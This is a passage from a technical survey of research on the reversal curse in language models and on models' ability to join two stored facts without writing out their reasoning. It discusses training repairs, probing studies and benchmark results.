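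The researchers trained small models from scratch on these families. The training text gave each relationship in both forms for most families but left out the inverse statements for the families in the test. With suitable training settings, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like the one about A's son. They did far worse on questions that reversed the order of the names. The same gap appeared for relations such as "friend", which are their own inverse, so the models had no separate inverse relation to misunderstand.

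The study also tested whether the models could apply the rule to new people. The prompt stated "A is the father of B" about names that had never appeared in training, and the model had to complete "B is the son of". Accuracy was close to zero with 2,000 training families. With 10,000 it was about 95%, provided that the text stated the facts in enough different wordings. GPT-2 small, an older pretrained model, improved similarly after further training on this text, from under 40% with 30,000 families to about 99% with 50,000.

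So a model can learn what "father" and "son" mean and still be unable to get from B to A when the fact is stored only in its weights. This fits the toy memory. However, the study used text generated from templates and tested few relations beyond family ties and friendship. It also did not test reversal in GPT-2 small, so its evidence separating order from meaning comes only from models trained for the study.

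### Ways to repair the failure

If the reverse entry is missing, training can add it. Researchers have added reversed copies of the training sentences or rearranged the sentences' parts. Each reversed copy trains the model to produce A after B, which fills in aₒᵤₜ bᵢₙᵀ. Zhu and colleagues warn that changing the data may make a model worse at other tasks. They also consider a loss that treats both orders alike, but point out that a model trained that way on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John". With either method, the reversal is built into the training, so the model has not inferred it.

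Another approach changes what the model has to predict. In masked language modelling, the method used to train the BERT models, the training program hides some tokens in a sentence and the model fills them in from the words on both sides. When the program hides A in "A's mother is B", the model has to produce A from B, so training stores something like the missing link from B to A without reversing the sentence. Models that write from left to right can be trained in a similar way if the program shows them a sentence with gaps and then trains them to write the complete sentence.

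Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared these two methods with ordinary next-token training. They showed the models most facts in both orders and tested them on facts they had seen in one order only. The simplest test used 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, and the models learned these from scratch. The others used pretrained models, BERT-Large for masked modelling and Google's Gemma-3 4B for left-to-right training, with made-up nouns or with the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. Ordinary training scored close to 0% in reverse. The other methods did much better:

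| Test | Masked modelling | Left-to-right with masked copy | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Made-up nouns | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column comes from an experiment in which the program still hid B and the words for the relation but never hid A (the "source entity" in this paper). Accuracy fell to zero in every test even though the models still filled in gaps with context on both sides, so seeing the whole sentence is not enough. These methods succeed because they make the model recover A from B, as the gradient argument predicts. On the simple test, left-to-right models had some success whenever the program sometimes hid A, but masked models succeeded reliably only when it hid both A and B.

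The gap between the two middle columns is weak evidence of which method is better, at least on the pretrained models. BERT-Large and Gemma-3 differ in size, design and previous training, and any of these could explain the gap.

Masked diffusion models learn by filling in gaps too, and on the benchmarks described earlier LLaDA answered most reverse questions correctly. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches such a model to recover A when B comes after the gap. A reverse question puts B before the gap, and it isn't obvious why the training should carry over. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* offers an explanation for a one-layer model. In that model, B's support for A as the missing word is α × Y_AB, where Y_AB is a stored weight for how strongly B favours the answer A, and α is the amount of attention from the gap to B's position.

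Many current models encode position in a way that affects α but not Y_AB. Training with B after the gap therefore raises the same Y_AB that the model uses to answer a question with B before the gap. Answering that question also requires that α not be too small. The researchers prove that attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, but the proof relies on an assumption about the vectors that they call an idealization. They found signs of the same mechanism in LLaDA and Dream, two large diffusion models.

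Masked diffusion reduces the reversal curse but does not remove it. *DiffER* (2026) attributes part of what remains to hiding single tokens. If training hides "New" and leaves "York" visible, the model can fill the gap from the other half of the name and learns nothing about the fact. The paper's method always hides the whole name, balances the two directions in the training signal and adds training on inverse relations.

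In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (February 2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues add sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. They leave the model, the loss and the order of the facts unchanged. A pretrained model with a billion parameters answered up to 50% of reverse questions when trained on these sentences along with facts like "Alice's husband is Bob", compared with almost none when trained on the facts alone.

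Their explanation, which they prove for a one-layer model, is that gradient descent tends to find a weight matrix that fits the training data and has a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the matrix can be built from a few simple patterns. For example, a two-by-two matrix can have the cues Alice and Bob as columns and the answers Alice and Bob as rows. If the training text contains only the forward fact, which links the cue Alice to the answer Bob, the rows are (0, x) and (1, 0), where x is the reverse entry. The nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the reverse entry stays at 0.

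The identity sentences put large numbers, say 2, on the diagonal, so the rows become (2, x) and (1, 2). The nuclear norm is now about 4.12 if x is 0, falls to its minimum of 4 when x is 1, and rises again for larger x. The simplest grid is therefore the symmetric one, where the reverse entry equals the forward one, so the model fills in the reverse fact.

After "Bob", both Bob and Alice have positive entries in the grid, so the model still needs the relation to choose between them. Ma and colleagues assume that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband". The forward relation pushes the model towards husbands, so its negative pushes it towards wives, and Alice is the only wife with a positive entry for Bob. This assumption builds in part of what the model is supposed to work out, although word vectors do show roughly this kind of regularity, and the family experiments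 suggest that models can learn which relations are inverses. The result also limits the claim by Coda-Forno and colleagues that reversal depends on training the model to predict the source given the target, because the identity sentences train the model to predict Alice, but never from Bob.

### One record or two

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once and reach it from either name, or it might store two separate records that happen to agree. When the fact changes, correcting a single record updates both answers, but two records have to be corrected separately, and the model could end up giving the old answer in one direction and the new answer in the other.

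Most of the repairs appear to make the model store a fact twice, once for each direction. Reversed text clearly does this, since it trains each order separately. The account of masked diffusion also implies two records, even though it relies on a shared weight. In that account, the model uses Y_AB for every question that gives B and asks for A, wherever B stands in the sentence, and Y_BA for questions that give A and ask for B. Training sets both numbers from the same sentence because random masking sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

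Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded feed-forward activations in the models that had learned to reverse. They did this just before the model answered, once for "A > …" and once for the reverse, "B < …", and measured the angular distance between the two, averaged over 20 facts. They reasoned that if the model used one record for both, a fact and its reverse should be closer together than two unrelated facts. In both methods the reverse stayed far from the original.

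The activations for a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be related by a fixed rule, much as the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ by about the same amount as those for "man" and "woman". To test for this, the researchers subtracted the activations of each reverse fact from those of the original, and did the same with other facts, some about the same entity, some with the same relation and some unrelated. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, to tell the genuine reversals from the rest. For the left-to-right models, the probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. For the masked models, it mainly confused them with facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that both kinds of model store the two directions as separate entries.

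The evidence is limited because a linear probe can miss a nonlinear rule, as the researchers acknowledge, and the largest model had four billion parameters. The paper also contradicts itself, since its discussion of the distances attributes grouping facts by subject to the left-to-right models and its conclusion attributes it to the masked models. Measuring activations just before the answer is a more basic problem. The answer to one question is B and the answer to the other is A, so the activations there would probably differ even if the model had used the same record a few layers earlier.

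Editing offers a test that doesn't depend on comparing activations. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that in a diffusion model, which can predict in either direction, an edit fitted to one form of the question may have no effect on the reverse. This is what one would expect if the model stored the fact in two separate entries, each reached from a different direction. The paper's method edits the fact from both sides.

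*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues instead that models store facts in both directions but have trouble recalling them in reverse. It tested 13 models on real facts in both directions. All but one did worse on the reverse questions, with GPT-5 scoring 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. The gap disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where nine models did better in reverse and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

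The toy memory suggests another explanation. A multiple-choice question puts the candidates in the prompt, so a model with only the forward entry could look up each candidate's mother and pick the one whose mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It would not need an entry that starts from her. Since these are real facts, many of them probably appeared in both orders in the training text, so the test is weak evidence about facts learned in only one order.

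A model could in principle store a fact once and use it in both directions, if it had only one vector for each entity and stored facts in the vectors themselves. Suppose Tom Cruise is (1, 0), his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, is (0, 1), and "mother of" is a quarter turn anticlockwise. Turning Cruise's vector gives Pfeiffer's, and turning Pfeiffer's back gives Cruise's. The matrix for the turn is the same for every mother and child, so the fact about these two is stored in the positions of their vectors relative to each other. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would move the vectors into those positions. If the model had learned from other families that "child of" is the opposite turn, it could then get from Pfeiffer to Cruise without being trained on the reverse statement.

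Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that transformers can learn to reverse under similar conditions. They represented each entity as one learnable vector instead of a name made of tokens. The models saw facts about one set of entities in both directions and facts about another set in only one, and had to supply the missing direction. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. These are the best test scores from any point in training, so they somewhat overstate how well the models did. When Wang and Sun gave the same entities two-token names, like a first and last name, and trained the models in the usual way, accuracy on the reverse questions was 0.0%.

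"Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?" attributes the curse to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the question of how a brain or network combines scattered pieces of information into one concept. A transformer builds its representation of an entity in the lower layers when it reads the entity's name, and in the upper layers when it is about to produce that name. Nothing ties the two representations together, so training on "A is B" changes how the model represents B as an answer but not how it represents B when B appears in the prompt.

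They also identify a problem of interference. The network computes an entity's vector from its name, so training can change the vector only by changing weights that other names use too. If α and β are the hidden activations for A and B, a training step changes A's vector by

Δa = −η |α|² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss. The first term is the change that A needs. The second is a change meant for B, and its size depends on how much the activations for the two names overlap. Two people with similar names would therefore disturb each other's records.

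To deal with the first problem, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the next entity's internal representation instead of its name. This restored much of their ability to reverse facts, but performance fell as the models got deeper or as more entities shared a first or last name. Adding a memory layer that gives each name nearly separate weights improved performance a great deal, but it did not help models that still predicted names.

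Reversal also let these models use stored facts to work out new ones. If a model has learned that X equals 5, that Y equals 3 and that X plus Y equals Z, adding the numbers gives it a fact that runs from 8 to Z. It has to reverse that fact before it can use the value of Z in another sum. On arithmetic puzzles made of up to about 6,500 such facts, Wang and Sun's design outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from early 2025 that had all the facts in their prompts. Standard transformers that had to recall the facts from their weights failed.

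Wang and Sun regard the other repairs as workarounds because they leave the two directions unconnected. But Wang and Sun measured whether their own models gave the right reverse answers and did not look inside them for a single record of each fact, so the claim that these models store a fact once rests on the design. They also had to specify where in the network each entity's representation would be. The memory layer assumes that every name belongs to a different entity, so it would interfere with learning about anyone with two names.

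## How well models join two stored facts

A reverse question asks for one fact in the opposite order from the one the model learned. A two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" needs two facts, each in the order the model learned it: Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The reversal curse therefore gives no reason to expect models to fail at two-hop questions. They often do, although their measured success ranges from chance level to more than 80%, depending on the test.

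### Scoring a two-hop question

A model that doesn't know whom Russ married has little chance of naming his spouse's birthplace. For each case, researchers therefore ask the model both one-hop questions and the two-hop question. Among the cases where it answers both one-hop questions correctly, they report how often it also answers the two-hop question correctly without writing a chain of thought.

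Suppose a model is tested on 100 such cases. It answers both one-hop questions correctly in 60 of them, and the two-hop question correctly in 24 of those 60, so its score is 24/60, or 40%. It might also get the two-hop question right in five of the other 40 cases, where it lacks at least one of the facts. Those five don't count towards the score, but they are a warning sign, because the model must have reached the answers without joining the two facts.

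Press and colleagues introduced an earlier, opposite measure, the compositionality gap, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023). Balesni and colleagues define it as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer both of the underlying questions. The gap is 60% in the example. Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models.

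Both measures depend on deciding which facts the model knows, and a single right answer may be luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) asked about each fact in several wordings and counted it as known only if the model got it right every time. The paper tested small open models on questions about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. The stricter rule excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that the usual rule accepts. But it lowered the models' overall failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge of the individual facts accounts for a small part of the failures.

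### Right answers without the bridge entity

A test can also overstate success by counting a shortcut as joining two facts. This is likely when the facts are real and well known. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 famous chains of facts. The models knew nearly all the individual facts and answered 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions. One chain runs from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, where a model could use the same kind of shortcut as in the chain from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono.

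The models' mistakes are harder to explain away. They typically answered with the bridge entity, giving "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, apparently because they had made the first hop but not the second.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that removes shortcuts as far as possible. In one of their examples, the model has to finish a sentence by naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could reach this answer without using 1984, because Johansson is American and many pages mention her and the United States together. It could also ignore Johansson, since "the United States" is a good guess after the words "hosted in the country of".

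To reduce the chance that models were relying on a learned association between the person and the answer, Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion public documents as a stand-in for the unpublished training text of commercial models. They dropped every question whose first and last items appeared together in any document, under any of their known names, which left 7,232 of about 100,000 questions. As a further check, they repeated the search on the web with Google, and the models still did well on the types of question where they had done well before.

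To deal with guessing, they asked each question again with the key information missing, for example with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. If a model answered both the full question and this version correctly, they excluded the case for that model. This can exclude real successes, because a model that could guess the answer may still have joined the two facts.

They also had to keep the models from reasoning in writing. They turned the questions into sentences with a blank to fill, told the models not to reason before answering, and threw out answers that state the bridge entity before the final answer, such as "1984, United States".

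For comparison, they built a second set of questions with nearly the same mix of topics but none of these precautions. Average scores on it were about three times as high. They also checked the celebrity questions used by Press and colleagues against a public collection of training text. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. That figure probably exaggerates the problem. All 468 questions asking for the rounded latitude of a celebrity's country failed the check, presumably because a number like 38 appears somewhere on a page about almost anyone.

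### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from 2024 or earlier. The two best performers did very well on some questions and almost uniformly badly on others:

| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

A question with a country as the bridge might ask for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. One with a year as the bridge might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The overall score is close to the score for years because 6,975 of the test's 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country, since the search for shared documents removed most of the questions about countries. With a different mix of questions, the same models could have scored 50% overall.

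The scores cover only questions whose single facts the models had right, so missing knowledge was not the limit. The difficulty of the questions was not the limit either, because GPT-4o reached 92.8% overall when it could write out its steps, and models that did so performed about equally well on countries and years. Size helped only a little. GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher than its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on questions where both models knew the single facts.

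The strongest evidence that a model can join two facts it learned separately comes from a much weaker model, OLMo 7B. Its developers published its training text in the order it was used, along with copies of the model saved during training. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm that the first and last items of a question had never appeared together in that text. They found 110 two-hop questions for which OLMo had learned both single facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and for 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. One question asked for the national anthem of the country where the Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, and OLMo answered "Lupang Hinirang", the anthem of the Philippines.

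Newer models have scored better on real facts, though on a less strict test. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) used facts about popular people, places and works from the public database Wikidata to write questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They tested open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. When a model knew every fact needed, it correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, but 12% or less of questions that needed four facts and 2% to 6% of those that needed six.

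The newer models are only one possible reason why these scores are so much higher than Yang and colleagues' 8%. Detkov and colleagues removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked items that should be connected only through a bridge, but web pages could still mention those items together. An article about *Jaws*, for example, could easily give Steven Spielberg's year of birth. Detkov and colleagues' questions also cover 30 relations between popular entities, while almost all of Yang and colleagues' questions are about years. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is progress.

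### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues kept models from using shortcuts by inventing both facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 693 made-up triplets, such as Russ, Hay and Showing.

They split the triplets into two groups. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two single facts and also the two-hop question, answered once with the intermediate step and once without it. These answered questions were meant to teach the models to expect two-hop questions and how to answer them. For the other 243 triplets, the models saw only the single facts in training and were then tested on the two-hop questions. With thirty wordings of each fact and each answered question, the training set had 68,580 examples.

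The models learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on two-hop questions about the remaining couples when they could write out the intermediate step, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. When they had to answer directly, all four scored at chance level, even though they had seen 450 examples of the skill. The researchers could measure the probability of any answer in the two open models, and the right birthplaces were never more probable during training than birthplaces shuffled among the questions. Two attempts to help Llama 3 by intervening in its layers during training also failed.

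Two changes to this set-up produced better results. In one, Balesni and colleagues always put the two facts about a couple in the same training document, with the marriage first and the birthplace second. Llama 3 then answered some of the two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step. This is weak evidence that it joined the facts because, as the researchers note, a document that mentions Russ and then Showing trains the model to expect Showing after Russ, without using Hay as a link. Putting both facts in one document may therefore create the shortcut that invented facts were meant to rule out.

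The other change was to invent only the first fact. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked about the language, for example who created it or when it was released. Llama 3 had learned about Scala in pretraining, but no pretraining document could have linked Scala to an invented person. Without a chain of thought, the model answered correctly about 20% of the time across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each.

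That 20% is a share of all the questions, including those where the model didn't know the second fact. Llama 3 recalled more than 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones. If every right answer required both facts, it correctly answered roughly 31% of the questions for which it knew both. This estimate is rough because the 20% and 65% figures are averages over 63 kinds of question. Still, Llama 3 did much better than it had with two invented facts, and the researchers found that differences in learning rate, length of training and number of paraphrases did not explain the gap.

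### When the prompt states the facts

Models are usually better at joining two facts when both are in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3, with no fine-tuning, a prompt containing the facts about Russ and Hay mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. It answered some of the two-hop questions directly, whereas it had done no better than chance on any of them when the same kind of facts were in its weights.

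Detkov and colleagues found a larger difference. They replaced every name in a Wikidata chain with an invented one, so that the models could not rely on memory, and put the chain's facts in the prompt among 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. Every model answered every two-hop question correctly, compared with 37% to 64% from memory. With three facts, the models still scored at least 94%. Scores fell on longer chains, and with six facts the best model, Kimi, scored 29%.

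With real names, which let a model use both the prompt and its memory, scores on six-fact chains rose to between 36% and 71%. Invented names had ruled out help from memory, which also made the test harder, because a model that loses track of a real chain can otherwise fall back on what it remembers.

Stating the facts in the prompt does not always help this much. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 open models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points with meaningless two-letter names, and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The three models from the Wikidata test named a direct neighbour correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. A Wikidata chain has a single path, and the question states each relation along it. Each point in the network has about three neighbours on average, so the model has to search for a path. It must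 also check that the point it reaches isn't a direct neighbour.

Smaller models did poorly on an even simpler question. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens each. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, followed by statements that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of one of these others. Picking at random among the three years gives the right answer 33.3% of the time, and almost all the models scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu placed 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements.

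Every model scored at least 99% when the prompt stated five birth years and the question asked for one of them, so the models could read the prompt well enough. Replacing birth years with cities or colleges, or rewording the question, did not change the two-hop result.

These models had only been pretrained, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions or reason. This is a large difference from the Llama 3 8B that Balesni and colleagues tested, which has as many parameters as Allen-Zhu's largest models. Allen-Zhu recommends adding two-hop examples early in pretraining, because skills missing at the end of pretraining can be hard to teach afterwards.

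### What the models had practised

If a model has to learn from examples how to join facts, the results with invented facts might depend on which examples it was trained on. Balesni and colleagues trained their models on many two-hop answers, but none used Hay or anyone else in the test group as the bridge.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this directly. They used a set of 100,000 made-up biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li had written, and gave each person a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in two-hop statements in the pretraining text, such as when a person's friend was born. The others, the held-out group, appeared only in biographies that stated single facts. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them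 on the rest of that group and on the held-out group. These are some of the results for a small model with the GPT-2 design:

| Two-hop statements in pretraining | Two-hop score, first group | Two-hop score, held-out group | Single facts, held-out group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Only with the bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Only with the bridge unnamed | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Both, in sentences and in database format | 76% | 1% | 82% |

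The model learned to answer two-hop questions only about people who had appeared in two-hop statements during training. This held for all nine kinds of extra text the researchers tried, and for a model with a Llama-style design, which reached 78% on questions about those people. Statements that name the bridge didn't help on their own. They resemble a chain of thought, but the test requires an answer without one.

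Accuracy on questions that joined three facts stayed at 1% or 2%, even for people in the first group. A model that had learned a general way to use one fact to look up the next should have done better. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught the model associations about particular people.

Two other experiments suggest that the second of the two facts matters most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts made of abstract symbols. It eventually answered new two-hop questions whose second fact had served as a second step in training, even if the first had never appeared in a two-hop example. When the second fact had not been used that way, the model's accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*,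 report the same for a standard transformer and two variants, which never correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions whose bridge entity had not been a bridge in training. Some redesigned models could answer such questions, but most of them lost much of that ability when trained on every token, as language models are.

This would explain why Llama 3 could combine an invented fact about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with a real one about Scala. Its pretraining text probably contained many phrases that required a reader to work out that a description referred to Scala and then connect Scala to something else, but nobody had written about Hay that way. The same may apply to countries and years. Writers often mention the capital or president of someone's home country without naming the country, but they rarely mention the Nobel laureate of the year in which someone was born. Yang and colleagues suggest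 something similar, but they could not inspect the training text of the models that did best.

The explanation makes a prediction that Balesni and colleagues did not test. They conclude that a model can join two facts as long as one comes from pretraining, but in their experiment that was always the second fact. If the second fact has to be familiar in that role, a model should fail when only the first fact comes from pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned on the invented name of Martin Odersky's cat should be unable to name the cat of the creator of Scala without first writing "Odersky".

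The experiments that trained models on symbols and biographies used small models, the largest with under a billion parameters. A bigger model might learn a general method for joining two facts from enough examples. GPT-4o did not learn one when fine-tuned on 450 couples, but pretraining data is much more varied.

Training after pretraining can also change how well a model joins facts while barely changing what it knows. Yu and colleagues compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that recalled single dates about equally reliably. On questions that required comparing two dates, Qwen3, whose developers had rewarded it for answers they could check, failed on none of 17. Qwen2.5 failed on 3 of 25, and DeepHermes, which had learned by imitating written reasoning, failed on 9 of 19.

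These samples are small, and guessing which of two events came first is right half the time. Yang and colleagues left comparisons out of their test for this reason. The questions also have no bridge entity, so a model can look up each date without the other. In a better-controlled experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 further on chains of two or more dates. The model's failure rate on four-date questions fell by 45 to 62 points, while its knowledge of the single dates changed by 1 to 3 points. The improvement carried over only weakly to chains of lengths it wasn't trained on.

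Two-hop accuracy therefore depends on the kind of question as well as the model, and a model's score on questions about countries does little to predict its score on questions about years or about a person it read about only once. The benefit of writing out the intermediate step is much more consistent. Even on the date questions, it cut failures to between a third and a fifth of what they were without it.

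## Why two stored facts fail to join in one pass

To say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to identify Hay and then find Hay's birthplace in a single pass. Researchers have two main explanations of why this often fails. In the layer-order account, the model identifies Hay only after the pass has gone through the layer that stores Hay's birthplace. In the mismatch account, the model identifies Hay in time, but the vector that represents Hay as an answer differs from the one the model uses to look up facts about Hay.

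### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

*Hopping Too Late* traced questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers limited shortcuts by dropping any question that a model could still answer when a part such as "Imagine" or "the performer of" was left out. They compared questions that each model got right with those it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

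Patchscopes, the method used to read the activations, copies the vector that the model computed at one position and layer into a different prompt. That prompt lists a few entities with short descriptions, and the copied vector replaces the next entity. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector must have carried information about him.

The successful passes had three stages. First, the early layers found the bridge entity. The researchers could read Lennon's name from the activations at the word "Imagine" in roughly half to three quarters of the cases. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the name first appeared at layer 9 on average. Next, the middle layers carried information from "Imagine" to the last word, "is", where the model produces its answer. When the researchers blocked "is" from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time, the answer often changed. Finally, "Yoko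 Ono" became readable at "is", on average at layer 13 or 14 in Llama 3 8B.

Each stage can go wrong. The model may not find Lennon, the bridge entity. This cannot explain most of the failures in Llama 3 8B, where the researchers could read the bridge equally often (46% of the time) whether the final answer was right or wrong. The transfer may also come too early. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge appeared at layer 9 on average and the transfer began at layer 10. When it answered wrongly, the transfer began at layer 7 and the bridge appeared at layer 12, so the last word may have collected its information before the model found Lennon. Llama 2 13B did not show this pattern. Finally, Lennon's name may arrive at layers that don't hold the fact about his wife.

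To test whether the late layers lacked the fact, the researchers took a vector from a late layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position and reran the rest of the pass. This lets the model use the early layers, which evidently hold many facts, a second time. With this technique, called back-patching, the models correctly answered 32% to 66% of the questions they had failed, depending on the model and the position.

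To get these figures, the researchers tried back-patching with many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. The researchers don't offer back-patching as a practical fix, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

### Putting the facts in the right order

Balesni and colleagues derived a rough prediction from the layer-order account. If each fact sits in a few neighbouring layers at a random depth, the fact about "Imagine" would come before the fact about Lennon half the time. If order were the only obstacle, a model that knows both facts should answer about 50% of two-hop questions correctly.

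They call this a lower bound because a network may store a fact more than once. If each fact has two copies at random depths, the order is unusable only when both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first. That happens in one of the six possible arrangements, so the model should succeed 83% of the time.

If facts were stored at random depths, the layer-order account could not explain the chance-level scores on invented couples, or the roughly 6% that the best commercial models of 2024 scored when the bridge was a year. But training may put nearly all facts in the same early layers. The second fact would then usually come too early to be used, and the account would predict scores far below 50%.

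Balesni and colleagues therefore forced the facts about their invented couples into layers in the right order. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the marriages while changing only layers 0 to 12, and on the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24. Then they trained all the layers on two-hop questions about other couples, and went through the whole sequence twice to limit forgetting. The model still failed to answer new two-hop questions directly. The loss on the right answers fell slightly but stayed close to the loss on shuffled answers.

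This is strong evidence that layer order is not the whole explanation, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning. Training in stages made the model worse at recalling the single facts and at answering with a chain of thought, which makes the result harder to interpret. But the model could still do both, and its direct answers did not improve.

In a second experiment, Balesni and colleagues tried to make the model find the bridge early. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 at the end of its description, such as "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the couples whose two-hop questions it saw in training, but not for the others, even though it could name the spouse when asked directly. Accuracy on new two-hop questions did not improve. Since the bridge was mostly missing from layer 10 in the test questions,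 the experiment cannot show whether the model would have used it. The researchers also point out that the added loss rewards finding the bridge but not using it to look anything up.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

The three-stage picture may be too simple. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B to test whether the final answer ever becomes readable before the first bridge entity, which should not happen if the models work through the hops in order. The test covered questions about real facts, with up to four hops, that the models answered correctly.

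On two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge first appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which was the expected order. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the first bridge at layer 5.6 and the answer at layer 4.2. Even on two-hop questions, the answer came first in 37% of cases where both the bridge and the answer could be read, and this share rose to 46% with three hops and 70% with four.

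The evidence for a reversal is weaker than it looks from these percentages. In GPT-J, the answer still appeared later than the first bridge on average, even with four hops. The text that Patchscopes generates from early layers is noisy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a common answer, such as a country, may appear by chance. They filtered the output to reduce this problem and found the same reversal in Llama 3, but by a smaller margin.

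Liu and colleagues suggest that the last word of the question can call up likely answers directly from the surrounding words while other layers are still computing the bridge. They liken this early signal to intuition. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few words lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject of the question did. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the subject mattered much more. The early signal resembles a shortcut, and because the questions concern real facts, the first and last items may well have appeared together in the training text.

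A model can use both routes. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), as cited by Balesni and colleagues, traced how the internal components of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, influenced one another and the answer. They found two-hop circuits, which are groups of components that carry out the two steps, alongside shortcut circuits. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a two-hop circuit would go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while a shortcut would link Dallas to Austin directly.

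### Two vectors for Hay

The mismatch account can be worked through in the toy memory that stored Tom Cruise's mother. Let A be Russ, B be Hay and C be Showing, and store both facts in one matrix:

W = bₒᵤₜ aᵢₙᵀ + cₒᵤₜ bᵢₙᵀ

If the input vectors have length one and are at right angles, cueing W with aᵢₙ returns bₒᵤₜ, so the memory correctly gives Hay as Russ's spouse. To reach Showing without writing anything, the network has to use this result as the next cue:

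W bₒᵤₜ = (aᵢₙ · bₒᵤₜ) bₒᵤₜ + (bᵢₙ · bₒᵤₜ) cₒᵤₜ

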